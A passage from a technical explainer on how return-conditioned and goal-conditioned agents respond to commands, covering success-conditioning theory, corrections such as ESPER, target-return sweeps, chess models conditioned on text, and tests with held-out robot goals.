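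Randomness in the environment can limit an agent's performance even with unlimited data. In another example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, an agent chooses once between two actions and receives 1 for success and 0 for failure. With ε = 0.1, the good action succeeds 90% of the time and the bad action 10%. The behaviour policy picks the good action only 10% of the time, so it succeeds in 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%, of episodes.

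Half of those successes came from the good action and half from the bad one, at 9% of episodes each. An agent that has learned the command "earn 1" therefore picks each action half the time. It succeeds in 50% of its episodes (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1), whereas always picking the good action would succeed in 90%.

The evaluator has no better command to try. The only other return in the data is 0, and commanding it makes the agent pick the bad action about 99% of the time. The actual gap between target and achieved return is 0.5, which is within the theorem's limit of 0.1 × (1/0.18 + 2), or about 0.76.

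A more predictable environment doesn't help if the good action becomes rarer at the same rate. With ε = 0.01, the good action succeeds 99% of the time and the behaviour policy picks it 1% of the time. Half of the recorded successes still come from the bad action, and the command still produces success only 50% of the time.

### How much a command to succeed can change

The agent in this example does *success conditioning*: it chooses actions as they were distributed in recorded episodes that ended in success. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* gives an exact account of how much this can improve on the behaviour policy. Let Q(s, a) be the chance of success if the agent takes action a in state s and the behaviour policy β takes over from there, and let V(s) be the average of Q(s, a) over the actions that β takes. With success as the command, the Bayes formula becomes

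π₊(a | s) = β(a | s) · Q(s, a) / V(s)

This limits how much a command to succeed can change any one choice. Since Q cannot exceed 1, the command can multiply an action's probability by at most 1/V. If the recorded policy succeeds half the time from some state, the command can at most double the probability of any action there. An excellent action that the recorded policy takes 1% of the time in that state would still be taken at most 2% of the time.

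The main result is that three quantities are equal at every state:

- the relative gain, which is the rise in the chance of success from using π₊ for one step and β afterwards, divided by V(s)
- the *chi-squared divergence* between the two policies, which measures how far the action probabilities have moved: Σ [π₊(a | s) − β(a | s)]² / β(a | s), summed over actions
- the *action-influence*, which measures how much the recorded choice of action mattered: the standard deviation of Q(s, a) over the actions that β takes, divided by V(s), and then squared

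The two-action example confirms this.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Relative gain | (0.50 − 0.18) / 0.18 | 1.78 |
| Chi-squared divergence | (0.5 − 0.1)² / 0.1 + (0.5 − 0.9)² / 0.9 | 1.78 |
| Action-influence | (0.24 / 0.18)² | 1.78 |

A relative gain of 1.78 means the success rate rises by 178% of its original value, from 18% to 50%. Always picking the good action would give a relative gain of 4.

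In a longer task, the agent uses π₊ at every step, and its total relative gain from a state is at least as large as the action-influence there. Action-influence is a square and cannot be negative, so exact success conditioning never lowers the success rate.

However, a command to succeed may barely raise the success rate. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* gives the example of two arms, or options, that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, with a behaviour policy that picks each equally often. The better arm produced 50.5% of the recorded successes, so the agent picks it 50.5% of the time. Its success rate rises from 50% to 50.005%. Always picking the better arm would give 50.5%, so the command delivers 1% of the available gain. The action-influence is 0.0001, and it would be zero if the behaviour policy always made the same choice, since the data would contain no alternatives.

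This caution can also be described as a limit on how far a policy may move from the recorded behaviour. Among all policies within a certain chi-squared distance of that behaviour, averaged over the states that successful episodes visit, success conditioning gives the largest improvement to a first approximation. The limit equals the average action-influence over the same states. Because the data determine this limit, the evaluator cannot raise it by rewording the command.

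### Estimating the gain without running the agent

The equality lets an evaluator estimate the gain from a command without running new episodes. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* does this with recordings of successful episodes kept out of training. At each recorded state, the evaluator gets the probabilities of all actions under the behaviour policy and the success-conditioned policy, and computes the chi-squared divergence between them. Summing the divergences within each episode and averaging the sums across episodes estimates the relative improvement, to a first approximation. Using only the recorded actions would bias the estimate, because actions in successful episodes already favour success. An agent that also accepts an empty command can supply both policies.

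A value may be small because the recorded choices mattered little, as with the two arms, or because the network isn't using the command. Where situations recur often enough, the evaluator can tell these apart by comparing the success rates of different recorded actions in the same situation. If the rates differ widely but changing the command barely changes the action probabilities, the network isn't using the command.

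A large value is reassuring only if the network has learned the command accurately, since a badly trained network can also depart far from the recorded behaviour. In a deterministic environment, the network's success rate differs from that of the exact policy by at most √(Δ/2), where Δ is the amount by which its loss per successful episode exceeds the lowest possible. With Δ = 0.02, the difference is at most 10 percentage points. The bound is larger in a stochastic environment, because the agent may reach states that are rare in the successful recordings.

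### Why a higher target can give a lower average

The guarantee that success conditioning never lowers the success rate is compatible with the finding that high target returns reward luck, as another example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues shows. An agent chooses between a safe action and a gamble. With ε = 0.1, the safe action always gives a reward of 0.9, while the gamble has a 10% chance of giving 1 and otherwise gives 0. The behaviour policy picks each half the time and averages 0.5.

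With a target of 1, the agent always gambles, because no safe episode ever earned 1, and its average reward drops to 0.1. It now earns exactly 1 in 10% of episodes instead of 5%. The guarantee holds for the criterion in the command, but the evaluator cares about the average reward.

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* describes a success criterion under which the success rate matches the average return. For returns between 0 and 1, each episode counts as a success with a probability equal to its return, so an episode that earns 0.9 has a 90% chance of a success label. The guarantee then applies to the average return. The table compares this faithful criterion with two target returns.

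| Command | Share of safe choices | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| None (imitate the recordings) | 50% | 0.50 |
| Succeed, by the faithful criterion | 90% | 0.82 |
| Earn exactly 1 | 0% | 0.10 |
| Earn exactly 0.9 | 100% | 0.90 |

The same theory explains why one target beats the faithful criterion and the other does so much harm. For any substitute criterion, at a given state,

gain with substitute / gain with faithful criterion = √(I_sub / I_faithful) · correlation

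I_sub and I_faithful are the action-influences under the two criteria. The correlation compares how the criteria rank the actions, weighted by how often the behaviour policy takes each one. Both targets separate the actions more sharply than the faithful criterion does, with an action-influence of 1 against 0.64, which makes the change 1.25 times as large. With the faithful criterion, the agent gains 0.32. The target of 0.9 favours the same action, so the correlation is 1 and the agent gains 1.25 × 0.32, or 0.4. For the target of 1, the correlation is −1, so the agent loses 0.4.

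A threshold, such as "earn more than 0.75", works the same way. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* gives an example with 100 arms that the behaviour policy picks equally often. One special arm has an average reward of 0.9, with little variation. The other 99 average 0.5, with most rewards near 0 or 1. The faithful criterion raises the special arm's share only from 1% to about 1.8%. A threshold of 0.75 raises it further, because the special arm passes about 97% of the time and a typical ordinary arm about 33%. At a threshold of 0.99, the special arm passes only about 1.5% of the time and a typical ordinary arm about 6%, so the agent moves towards the worse arms. Raising a threshold can therefore help up to a point and then do harm, even though the agent follows every command correctly.

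### Lucky outcomes in experiments, and two corrections

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) tested Decision Transformers in environments where outcomes depend heavily on chance. In one, the agent can take a sure payment of 1 or try one of two gambles, and each choice makes up a third of the recorded episodes. One gamble also pays 1 half the time, but loses 2.5 on average. It accounts for a third of the recorded episodes that earned 1, so a perfect learner given a target of 1 takes it a third of the time and averages 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 2.5, or −0.17. The trained agent's best average was −0.02, while a value-based method earned the full 1.

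In a simplified version of the tile-sliding puzzle 2048, agents earned a reward of 1 for making a 128 tile and 0 otherwise. The return-conditioned agent won about 57% of its games, and the value-based agent won 70%. Increasing the training data from 5% to all 5 million steps didn't improve the return-conditioned agent. Winning is exactly what the evaluator wants here, so a mismatched target cannot explain the weak result. The theory suggests that the cause is how cautious success conditioning is. Many recorded wins were partly due to luck in where new tiles appeared, and the agent learned from the moves in those games too.

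To correct this, Paster and colleagues changed what the target return means. Their method, ESPER, works in three stages:

1. It sorts recorded episodes into groups. Training pushes the groups to reveal what the agent did, but penalises them if they help to predict what the environment did next. Lucky and unlucky episodes with the same behaviour then tend to end up together.
2. It replaces each episode's return with the average for its group.
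3. It trains an ordinary return-conditioned agent on these averages.

A target of 1 now means "act like the recorded behaviour that earns 1 on average". In the gambling task, the agent took the sure payment every time. It won 81% of its games of 2048, and in Connect Four, against an opponent that sometimes left one column unguarded, it averaged 0.99 out of 1. The size of the improvement in Connect Four is unclear, because Paster and colleagues give the uncorrected agent's best average as 0.2 in their text and 0.8 in their results table.

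They also proved when an agent can reliably achieve a commanded outcome. The outcome must occur in the data, and knowing that an episode ended with it must not change the probabilities of what the environment does after any history of states and actions. Winning a fair lottery fails the second condition, because the ticket's chance of winning becomes 100% once we know the episode ended in a win. The proof assumes unlimited data and an agent that remembers the whole episode.

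*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) takes a related approach. It conditions the agent on a learned summary of how an episode continues, and a training penalty removes information about chance events from that summary. To choose a command, the method draws many candidate summaries, estimates the average return for each and picks the one with the highest estimate. It was tested on the two-action example in which a command to succeed yields 50% success. After training on 1,000 recorded choices, the return-conditioned agent still had no preference between the actions, while the corrected agent did about as well as always choosing the good one.

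They also used a grid with slippery ice, where the agent may slide sideways instead of moving as intended. With fairly good recordings, the two methods performed similarly. When 70% of the recorded actions were random, the Decision Transformer was hardly better than plain imitation, while the corrected agent still performed reasonably well.

Both corrections have limits. ESPER needs a fairly accurate model of the environment, and its results vary with how the grouping turns out. Yang and colleagues note that their method still does not solve stitching. But in these experiments the corrected agents learned better behaviour from the same recordings, so missing information in the data did not cause the uncorrected agents' poor scores.

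### What a shortfall implies when the data supported more

In the two-action example, the evaluator can compare an agent's score with three success rates: 18% for the recorded behaviour, 50% for a network that has learned the command perfectly, and 90% for the best policy the data support. A score near 50% is no evidence that the network learned badly, even though it is 40 points below the best. A score near 18% suggests that the command has little effect on the network's actions.

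An agent that scores 50% has also learned more than its score shows. The command raises the probability of the good action from 10% to 50%, a factor of 5, and lowers that of the bad action from 90% to 50%, a factor of 5/9. The first factor is nine times the second, which matches how much more likely the good action is to succeed. The agent's outputs therefore show which action is better and by how much, although no command makes it act accordingly. The exponent w that Amin and colleagues use in π∗0.6 would make it act on this information. With w = 2, the agent picks the good action 90% of the time and succeeds in 82% of episodes. The 82% counts towards capability because the weights stay the same and the change is small and easy to state.

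This does not work for every shortfall. In a longer task, an action that leads to a high return only if better play follows, like opening the door in the maze, will look poor, and a larger exponent will make the agent avoid it more. In the 20-step example, an ordinary dataset contains no return high enough to favour the better path, so the agent never learned to prefer it. A value-based agent could have learned the better path from the same recordings, but that shows only what the data made possible, and the return-conditioned agent may still lack the ability.

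## Vary the target and check that the agent responds

The calculations so far assume a network that has learned its command perfectly. To find out whether a real one has, an evaluator can run a *sweep*, giving the same agent a range of commands and comparing the result with the request each time. A sweep of target returns takes four steps:

1. Choose eight or ten targets, from well below the agent's usual score to somewhat above the best score in its training data.
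2. Draw a set of starting situations and use the same set for every target, so that no target gets easier starts.
3. Run many episodes at each target, with the same rule for updating the target throughout.
4. Plot the average achieved return against the target return, along with the spread of individual episodes.

If the agent follows the command, the points lie on the diagonal, where achieved and target returns are equal. A vertical line at the highest recorded return shows which points test extrapolation.

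A rating sweep also needs opponents of known strength. Chess strength is usually given in Elo points, and a player 100 points above an opponent should score about 64%. *CHSM8* measures its model against the chess engine Stockfish, limited to a strength of 2000. With a draw worth half a win, scoring a share S of the points corresponds to

Elo = 2000 + 400 · log₁₀(S / (1 − S))

The version without text input scored 28% over 999 games, which gives a rating of 1837 on the engine's scale. Ratings on that scale may be higher or lower than those on the website whose games trained the model. So when an agent is given a target rating, whether raising the target by 400 points raises the measured rating by about 400 matters more than whether the two ratings match.

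Reports of a return sweep should give the slope of the curve along with the usual summary, the average absolute error that Tanaka and colleagues use, because the error alone can mislead. Suppose three agents receive targets of 40, 50 and 60. The first always earns 50, so its average error is only 6.7 although it ignores the target. The second always earns 20 more than the target, so its error is 20 although it follows every change. The third earns either 0 or 100, with probabilities that make its average equal the target, and its error is about 49. The slope is 0 for the first agent and 1 for the other two.

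### Choosing the range

It is better to sweep targets through fractions of the best recorded return for each start, say from 20% to 120%, because a single maximum rarely suits every start. If the best recorded episode earned 90 from an easy start and 40 from a hard one, a target of 90 has been reached from the easy start but is more than double anything recorded from the hard one.

When starts don't repeat, a second network can estimate this best return. Ordinary training would make it predict the average, which is too low. A loss that penalises underestimates more heavily pushes the prediction m upwards:

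Σ w · (R − m)², with w = ν if R is above m, and w = 1 − ν otherwise

The m that minimises this sum is called an *expectile*. If 10% of the episodes from some state earned 100 and the rest earned 0, then m is 10 for ν = 0.5, 50 for ν = 0.9 and about 92 for ν = 0.99. *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* trains its value estimates with a step-by-step version of this loss, with ν between 0.7 and 0.9. The step-by-step version can combine parts of different episodes, so its estimate may exceed what any single episode earned. The agent may be able to earn that much, but it has never received that number as a command. Where outcomes depend on chance, a high ν also pushes the estimate towards the results of lucky episodes, which the agent can't reliably repeat.

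The agent's network can also generate a target if it was trained to predict returns. Chen and colleagues trained such a network only on random walks through a small graph, where each step subtracted a point until the agent reached the goal. At each node, the network generated the largest possible return and then an action to match, which produced the shortest path.

A large network assigns some probability even to absurd returns, so using the largest one as the target is risky. A milder method is to reweight the predictions toward higher returns. Suppose the network predicts a return of 0 with probability 60%, 50 with 35% and 100 with 5%. Multiplying the weight by 10 for every extra 50 points makes the probabilities about 7%, 38% and 55%. A target drawn from the new distribution is usually high but still plausible under the network's predictions for this start.

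A target can also be too low for the agent to reach. *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification* shows one run in a small maze for each of the targets 10, 40 and 80, and the achieved returns were 37.80, 46.85 and 80.16. Each of the 300 steps gives a reward of e^(−distance to the goal). To get a return of only 10, the agent would have to stay about 3.4 units from the goal throughout. The maze may have no room for that, in which case the agent could not have hit the target of 10.

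### When the training data are unavailable

Many evaluators receive only the trained agent, without its training data. They can start with the target its developers used and try higher and lower targets until the achieved return stops changing with the target. The points where this happens give a rough idea of where the training data ran out, though a limit to the agent's ability or to what the environment allows would have the same effect. If a person, a scripted program or another agent scores higher in the same environment, the environment isn't the limit. Without the training data, it is much harder to tell whether the limit comes from that data or from the agent's ability.

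A short description of the data can still be useful. *CHSM8* states that its text training used only moves by players rated 2200 or above. An evaluator who knew only this could predict that the model had no training examples that connect a request for beginner's play with a beginner's moves.

### The first sweeps and the Seaquest result

Chen and colleagues published the first target sweeps of the Decision Transformer in 2021. Achieved returns were highly correlated with the target on every task, and almost matched it in Pong and on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Walker. In Seaquest, an Atari submarine game, Chen and colleagues could set the target above the return of the best episode in the training data, and concluded that the network can sometimes extrapolate.

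An agent can therefore exceed the best recorded return, but Seaquest is a modest example. In the main comparison the agent scored only 2.5 there, compared with 100 for a professional player. Its training data were a 1% sample of another agent's experience while it was learning. With so much room for improvement, the agent may have beaten the record by doing only a little more of what was already in the recordings. The result is weak evidence that a target can make an agent outperform recordings that are already good.

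### Agents that hardly respond

Tanaka and colleagues ran the Decision Transformer on a simulated four-legged robot for 100 episodes at each target return. The training data contained a wide range of returns. They tracked the target minus the reward earned so far, which should be 0 at the end of an episode if the agent earns exactly the target. It fell far below 0 for every target, so the agent earned much more than requested.

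*Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* traced the problem to attention, the set of weights with which a transformer averages its inputs. The weights add up to 1, so more weight on the states leaves less for the returns. In the first layer, most of the weight went to states and very little to the target. The paper's model keeps the returns in a separate sequence. One part of the network averages over returns alone, so the states can't take weight from them. Another part rescales and shifts each state and action by amounts computed from the return at the same step. Compared with the Decision Transformer, this reduced the error between target and actual return by 54.9% on simulated robots and by 34.4% on Atari games.

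Low attention in one layer doesn't prove that a network ignores its target, because a small weight can carry a strong signal. The sweep tests this directly. A different network learned to follow the target much better from the same kind of recordings, which is good evidence that the recordings weren't the whole problem.

Chen and colleagues found that achieved return closely matched the target on some robots, but Tanaka and colleagues found a poor match on another, so a good sweep on one task doesn't show that the same design will respond as well on the next. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) calls this match fundamental but often overlooked. Its remedy is to alter the target slightly during training and reward the network for actions that reflect the difference.

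### Removing the best episodes

The most direct way to separate coverage from other causes is to change only the coverage. *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* did this in 2025 with Hopper and Walker, two simulated robots that hop and walk. The researchers deleted the episodes with the highest returns, trained on the rest and ran a sweep of target returns that extended past the new maximum.

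The Decision Transformer often missed targets in the ranges where few episodes remained. A network trained to fill in randomly hidden parts of an episode usually came closer. The researchers' own method, Doctor, came closest, including near and above the new maximum.

Doctor uses the target twice. At each step it draws N targets close to the requested one and generates an action for each. A value function then estimates how much each action would earn, and the agent takes the one whose estimate is nearest to the request. The error of the chosen action has a simple bound:

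error ≤ (gap between the target and the nearest candidate's true value) + 2 · (largest error in the value estimates)

If the nearest candidate is 3 points off the target and the estimates are wrong by at most 2, the chosen action is at most 7 points off. Adding candidates brings the nearest one closer to the target but doesn't make the estimates more accurate. With the best 10% of the Hopper data removed, the match improved as the number of candidates rose from 2 to 300.

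Without the value check, the error on complete medium-quality data rose from 16.2 to 26.2 for HalfCheetah and from 12.0 to 28.6 for Walker. For Hopper it rose from 10.4 to 12.9, which is within the variation between the three training runs. The check can only choose among actions that the network proposes, so the network could already produce better-matching actions when it received slightly different numbers. Much of the mismatch therefore came from the link between the number and the action.

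In a simulated clinic, the researchers set targets of 40% and 80% of the best return in recordings of a cautious treatment policy. The Decision Transformer hardly differed from plain imitation at either target. With Doctor, return was 22% higher than with imitation at the lower target and 65% higher at the upper one, while adverse events were 52% and 40% lower. Raising Doctor's target therefore increased both return and adverse events, and a plot of returns alone would not have shown the increase in adverse events.

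### A chess model that follows some commands and not others

An agent can respond strongly to one command and not at all to another. *CHSM8* trained a model on about 27 million records, each covering one player's side of a game, with written descriptions of how that player had played. After supervised training, a second stage trained the model to assign a game's moves a higher probability under their own description than under another game's. The table shows the final model's response to four commands, measured over 2,000 games per command.

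| Command | Behaviour measured | No command | This command | The three other commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castle queenside and storm the king with pawns | Games with queenside castling | 13% | 94% | 13% |
| Trade queens early | Games with queens traded by move 20 | 23% | 66% | 14% |
| Push pawns aggressively | Pawn moves, as a share of own moves | 25.1% | 31.9% | 26.5% |
| Attack the king at all costs | Checks, as a share of own moves | 6.8% | 7.5% | 5.4% |

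If we tested only the castling command, the model would seem very obedient. Most of that response was already present after supervised training, when the figure was 89%.

Requests about strength had no such effect. The version before the second stage played at 1794 Elo without a command. Its rating stayed within the uncertainty of that figure when it was told to play like an 800-rated player or to play badly on purpose, and requests for strong play didn't change it either. Commands that named particular bad habits did lower the rating. It dropped to 1605 when the model was told to move instantly and ignore every threat, and to 1637 when it was told to bring the queen out early and push random pawns.

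So the model can play worse, but the word "badly" doesn't make it. *CHSM8* explains that training never paired a description with weak play, because every described player was rated at least 2200. An earlier version had trained on rating labels. Its strength was 1828 without a command, 1765 to 1836 under eight requests for strong play and 1778 to 1839 under eight requests for weak play. A label changes behaviour only if the moves paired with it in training differ from those without it, and all these labels were paired with strong moves. The flat response to "play well" is therefore no evidence that the model was already playing its best.

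The same early version failed to respond to players' names for another reason. It compressed each description into a single list of numbers, and when the name was part of a longer sentence, that list identified the right player only 53% of the time. The later version, which processes each word separately and was trained on more games by named players, does respond to names. For 20 top players, giving the right name instead of another player's raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 53.7% to 55.5%. An evaluator who finds that an agent's behavior doesn't change with the command should check whether the encoding preserves the differences between commands.

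In *UniMaia*, Siu and Istead (2026) trained a chess model whose written prompts included player ratings. They balanced the training games across rating ranges so that weak players were well represented. In positions from the opening, middlegame and endgame, the probabilities of the top five moves shifted fairly smoothly as the rating in the prompt rose. When the rating was far below the training range, the model partly went back to stronger moves. The training games included no players below 600 because of the website's minimum rating. Siu and Istead suspect that at such low ratings the strong underlying chess network, whose weights they kept fixed, takes over.

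The two models differ in design as well as data, so this is not a controlled comparison. They were also tested differently. CHSM8 played full games, while Siu and Istead measured move predictions, and a small change in the chance of a blunder can decide many games. Siu and Istead also warn that small changes in wording can noticeably alter the moves, so any sweep that uses worded commands should repeat each one in several phrasings.

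### Blank, shuffled and contradictory commands

A sweep shows whether the result varies with the command. Controls show what the agent does without a useful command and whether it can tell a right command from a wrong one.

A *blank* command leaves the input empty. Chen and colleagues came close to testing this when they compared the Decision Transformer with plain imitation, which has no return input. They used the same kind of network for both methods in the games, but a simpler one for imitation with the robots because it did better than a transformer. In the table, a score of 100 represents the performance of a professional player in the two games and of an expert policy for the two robots.

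| Task and data | With a high target | Without a return input |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 138.9 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 17.3 |
| Hopper, one medium-quality policy | 67.6 | 63.9 |
| Hopper, a policy's learning history | 82.7 | 27.6 |
| Walker, one medium-quality policy | 74.0 | 77.3 |
| Walker, a policy's learning history | 66.6 | 36.9 |

For the robots, the agent with a target did much better only when the recordings were made as a policy improved. Episodes from a single finished policy were presumably more alike, leaving less for the target to distinguish. The networks also differed, so the target may not explain the whole gap.

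A blank command is a fair baseline only if the agent saw blank commands in training, because otherwise it is just another unfamiliar input. CHSM8's training left out 10% of the descriptions so that the model would see blanks. Its developer also found that training on text changed how the model played without text, and limited the change by holding fixed the part of the network that controls play without text.

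A *shuffled* command comes from a different episode. It is realistic but doesn't belong to the situation, so it separates the effect of the command's content from the effect of receiving any command. On held-out games, the supervised version of CHSM8 had a loss per move of 2.81 with the right description, 2.95 with none and 3.12 with another game's. The right description made the player's actual move about 1.35 times as probable as the wrong one did. This test needs no new games, but it can't replace playing them. A longer run of the second training stage widened the gap between right and wrong descriptions, but the response to the queen-trading command fell from 66.5% to 58.7%.

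A *contradictory* command asks for something other than what the situation suggests. It is the most useful control for robots, because a scene often gives the task away. The robot policy that did slightly better without its instruction, when each scene revealed the task, would have passed an ordinary test with correct instructions. A tester could put a cup and a bowl on the table in a scene where training always involved the cup, ask for the bowl and record what the robot picks up:

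- The bowl shows that the instruction directs the robot.
- The cup shows that the scene decides.
- Neither suggests that the unusual instruction disturbs the robot without directing it, or that it can't handle the bowl. Asking for the bowl in a scene where training did involve the bowl separates these two.

To test a target return, the evaluator can let a weak policy play the first part of an episode and then set a high target, so that the target conflicts with the agent's recent history. If the agent continues to play weakly, that history affects its actions more than the target does.

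### How many episodes a sweep needs

The number of episodes depends on how much returns vary by chance and how small a response the evaluator wants to detect. If σ is the standard deviation of the return and δ the difference between two commands, then a four-in-five chance of detecting it at the usual 5% level takes about

n = 16 · (σ / δ)² episodes for each command

With σ = 20, detecting a difference of 20 points takes 16 episodes per command, and detecting a difference of 5 points takes about 256. A jump in castling from 13% to 94% would be obvious after ten games. Changes in chess strength are much harder to detect. In the 999 games mentioned earlier, game scores had a standard deviation of about 0.36. A drop from 1837 to 1787 Elo lowers the expected score by about 0.054, so detecting it takes roughly 700 games per command.

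A flat result can rule out only changes large enough for the test to detect. Each of CHSM8's requests for weak play was tested over 300 games, compared with 1,000 games without a command. With that many games, the test could easily miss a drop of less than about 70 points, but following the command to play like an 800-rated player would have meant a drop of about 1,000.

Small samples are especially misleading when the evaluator compares many settings. One version of the model seemed to lose 66 Elo points under the attacking command in a 100-game test, but lost 165 when the test was repeated with 1,000 games. Even two batches of 1,000 games with the same weights gave different Elo ratings, 1817 and 1776.

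More episodes help only if they differ. An agent that always takes its most likely action will repeat the same game against an opponent that does the same, so the evaluator has to vary the starting positions. A thousand varied episodes can measure one trained network precisely, but a claim about the method behind it requires several networks trained separately.

### Reading the curve

Most sweeps resemble one of four shapes, or change from one to another along the range.

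| Shape | Possible explanations | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal: achieved return follows the target | The network has learned the command over this range | Raise the target further |
| Plateau: the curve follows the target, then levels off | The data, the agent's ability or the environment has reached its limit | Compare the level with the best recorded return and with other agents |
| Flat line: the same return for every target | The network ignores the command, training gave it no contrast, or behaviour changes without affecting the score | Compare action probabilities in the same situation under different commands |
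| Collapse: the return falls when the target goes too high | The command lies outside training, or it favours gambles | Look at the spread of individual returns |

A diagonal, where the agent earns the return it was asked for, is good evidence that the command works. But only its highest point is informative about the limit of the agent's ability, since an agent that earns 50 when asked for 50 has shown that it can earn at least 50.

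When an agent's return levels off at the best return in its training data, the cause may be a lack of better examples or a limit on the agent's ability. Training another copy without the best episodes, as in the Hopper and Walker experiments, helps to tell these apart. If the plateau drops to the new maximum, the data determined its level. The method itself can also cause a plateau. When the target exceeds the value of every candidate action, Doctor takes the best candidate, so raising the target further has no effect.

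An agent's behaviour can change a lot while its score barely moves. When commanded to trade queens early, CHSM8 nearly tripled its early queen trades, while its strength was 1784 Elo, against 1797 without a command. A tester who plotted only strength would have concluded that the command had no effect. The plot should therefore include the behaviour being commanded.

Diagnosing a collapse requires looking at individual episodes as well as the average. If a few episodes hit the target and many fail, this suggests that the agent is gambling because the target can be reached only by luck. The agent in the earlier example that gambled for a reward of 1 still got it one time in ten. If no episode comes near the target and the actions look erratic, the target is more likely outside the range that training covered, and testers have to look for the agent's best performance at lower targets.

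## Ask for goals that training did not cover

A target return is usually unfamiliar only because it is higher than those in training, whereas a goal can be unfamiliar in several ways, and an agent that copes with one may fail at another. In *Bilinear Flow Policy*, Jung, Sangeetha and colleagues (2026) distinguish goals outside the training data from goals that appeared in training but never together with the current state. A goal can also be unfamiliar because training paired it with the current state, but so many steps apart that the goal gave little guidance about the next action.

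In the maze, suppose some recorded walks pass through a hall, a kitchen and a study.

| Gap | What the recordings contain | Test |
|---|---|---|
| New goal | No walk enters the north-east room | Command a cell in that room |
| New pairing | Some walks lead from hall to kitchen and others from kitchen to study, but none from hall to study | Start in the hall and command the study |
| Long distance | Walks from hall to study exist, but they take 60 steps by many different routes | Start in the hall and command the study, then repeat with nearer cells along the way |

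Each test needs a matching set of familiar commands with the same time limit and similar starting positions. It also needs some evidence that the new goals can be reached.

### Hold out part of the workspace

To test new goals, the evaluator chooses a region before training and keeps every goal in it out of the training data. Relabelling can put those goals back. If the region is the north-east room and a recorded walk crosses it on the way elsewhere, relabelling turns the crossed cells into commands, and the room is no longer new. The evaluator has to delete such walks or stop the relabelling from choosing those cells. Deleting the walks makes the test harder because it also removes all experience of moving around in the room. Schaul and colleagues kept that experience for their fourth room and left out only its goals.

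Jung and colleagues held out goals in five simulated manipulation tasks. In one, a robot arm picks up a cube and carries it to a point in space. The point lay in one quarter of the workspace in all 200 demonstrations, and the held-out goals lay in the opposite quarter. They trained three networks per method, using the same demonstrations for every method, and tested each network on 100 episodes with familiar goals and 100 with held-out goals. The table gives average success over seven versions of the tasks.

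| Method | Cameras, familiar goals | Cameras, held-out goals | Exact positions, familiar goals | Exact positions, held-out goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goal-conditioned imitation | 91% | 30% | 93% | 43% |
| Imitation with built-in rotation symmetry | 96% | 42% | 92% | 78% |
| Comparison with a demonstration chosen by a fixed rule | 96% | 58% | 96% | 86% |
| Bilinear Flow Policy | 97% | 79% | 98% | 96% |

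The four methods perform almost equally well on familiar goals, so a test limited to those goals would have missed differences of about 50 points on held-out goals. Results on familiar goals can even be misleading. When Jung and colleagues gave the networks a more powerful architecture, success on held-out goals rose from 59% to 69% for Bilinear Flow Policy but fell from 30% to 20% for plain imitation. Success on familiar goals stayed between 94% and 99%.

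Bilinear Flow Policy generalizes further because it represents an unfamiliar input as a recorded situation, called the *anchor*, plus the difference between the current situation and the anchor. Suppose the demonstrations had targets 10, 20 and 30 cm to the right of the robot, and the evaluator commands 40 cm. With the 30 cm demonstration as the anchor, the difference is +10 cm. Training included this anchor and this difference (from 10 to 20 cm and from 20 to 30 cm), but not the two combined. The network turns the anchor and the difference into two short lists of numbers and multiplies them together, much as Schaul and colleagues' two-stream network did with states and goals. This works only if a few such products can describe how actions depend on the anchor and the difference. Before running the robot, the evaluator can check how well the training data covers the differences. Jung and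 colleagues found larger prediction errors where this coverage was poor.

They also tested two tasks on a real robot. In one, the robot had to insert a pipette into a test tube in a rack with 32 holes. The 133 demonstrations covered a block of 10 holes, and the test used the other 22, with five attempts at each. Plain imitation succeeded in 83% of attempts at the familiar holes and 18% at the new ones, compared with 97% and 50% for Bilinear Flow Policy. In the other task, placing a mug on a plate, plain imitation fell from 86% to 18% and Bilinear Flow Policy from 98% to 51%. They trained only one network for each method, but the results are consistent with the simulations.

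The plain policy often failed to grasp the mug or pipette, even though the object was where it had been in the demonstrations and only the destination was new. The robot could grasp the object when the goal was familiar, but an unfamiliar number in the goal input disrupted the grasp, which didn't depend on the goal. An evaluator who recorded only "pipette not inserted" would have missed this. Evaluators should therefore record how far each attempt got and where the robot went instead, in case it was pursuing a different goal.

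Success at a held-out goal is strong evidence of ability, because the agent can't have copied it from a demonstration with the same goal. The evidence covers only the tested distances from the training goals, though. In the mug task, the agent failed more often as the plate moved further from its positions in the demonstrations. A single average over the held-out region hides this trend, so it is better to plot success against distance to the nearest training goal. A failure alone doesn't show whether the task was too hard or the command was too strange, but its details sometimes do, as with the failed grasps.

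### Change how the goal is encoded

The same goal can be new in one encoding and familiar in another. Wang, Bellinger and colleagues (2025), in *Versatile and Generalizable Manipulation via Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Grounded Object Detection*, trained a simulated robot arm to reach for one of several objects on a table. They trained separate agents with three kinds of goal input:

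- a list of eight numbers, one per object, with a 1 for the requested object and 0 for the rest
- a generic picture of the object
- a *mask*, which is a black image with a white rectangle over the object as the camera on the arm currently sees it

Training used five objects, and the test added three new ones. A test counted as a success if one side of the gripper touched the right object.

| Goal input | Training objects | New objects |
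|---|---|---|
| List of eight numbers | 13% | 20% |
| Picture | 62% | 28% |
| Mask | 89% | 90% |

The entries for the three new objects were always 0 in training, so the network never learned how to respond to a 1 there. But this agent rarely succeeded with the training objects either, so its low score on new objects is weak evidence about generalisation. The agent with the picture partly learned the task, and its success rate fell by more than half when the picture showed a new object. New objects made no difference to the agent with the mask. A white rectangle looks the same over a new object as over a familiar one, so the command still resembled those in training.

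The three objects were therefore not too difficult for an arm trained in this way, so the 28% does not measure how hard they are to reach. This does not show that the agent with the picture had a hidden ability to reach them, because it was a different network, trained on different inputs, and may never have learned how.

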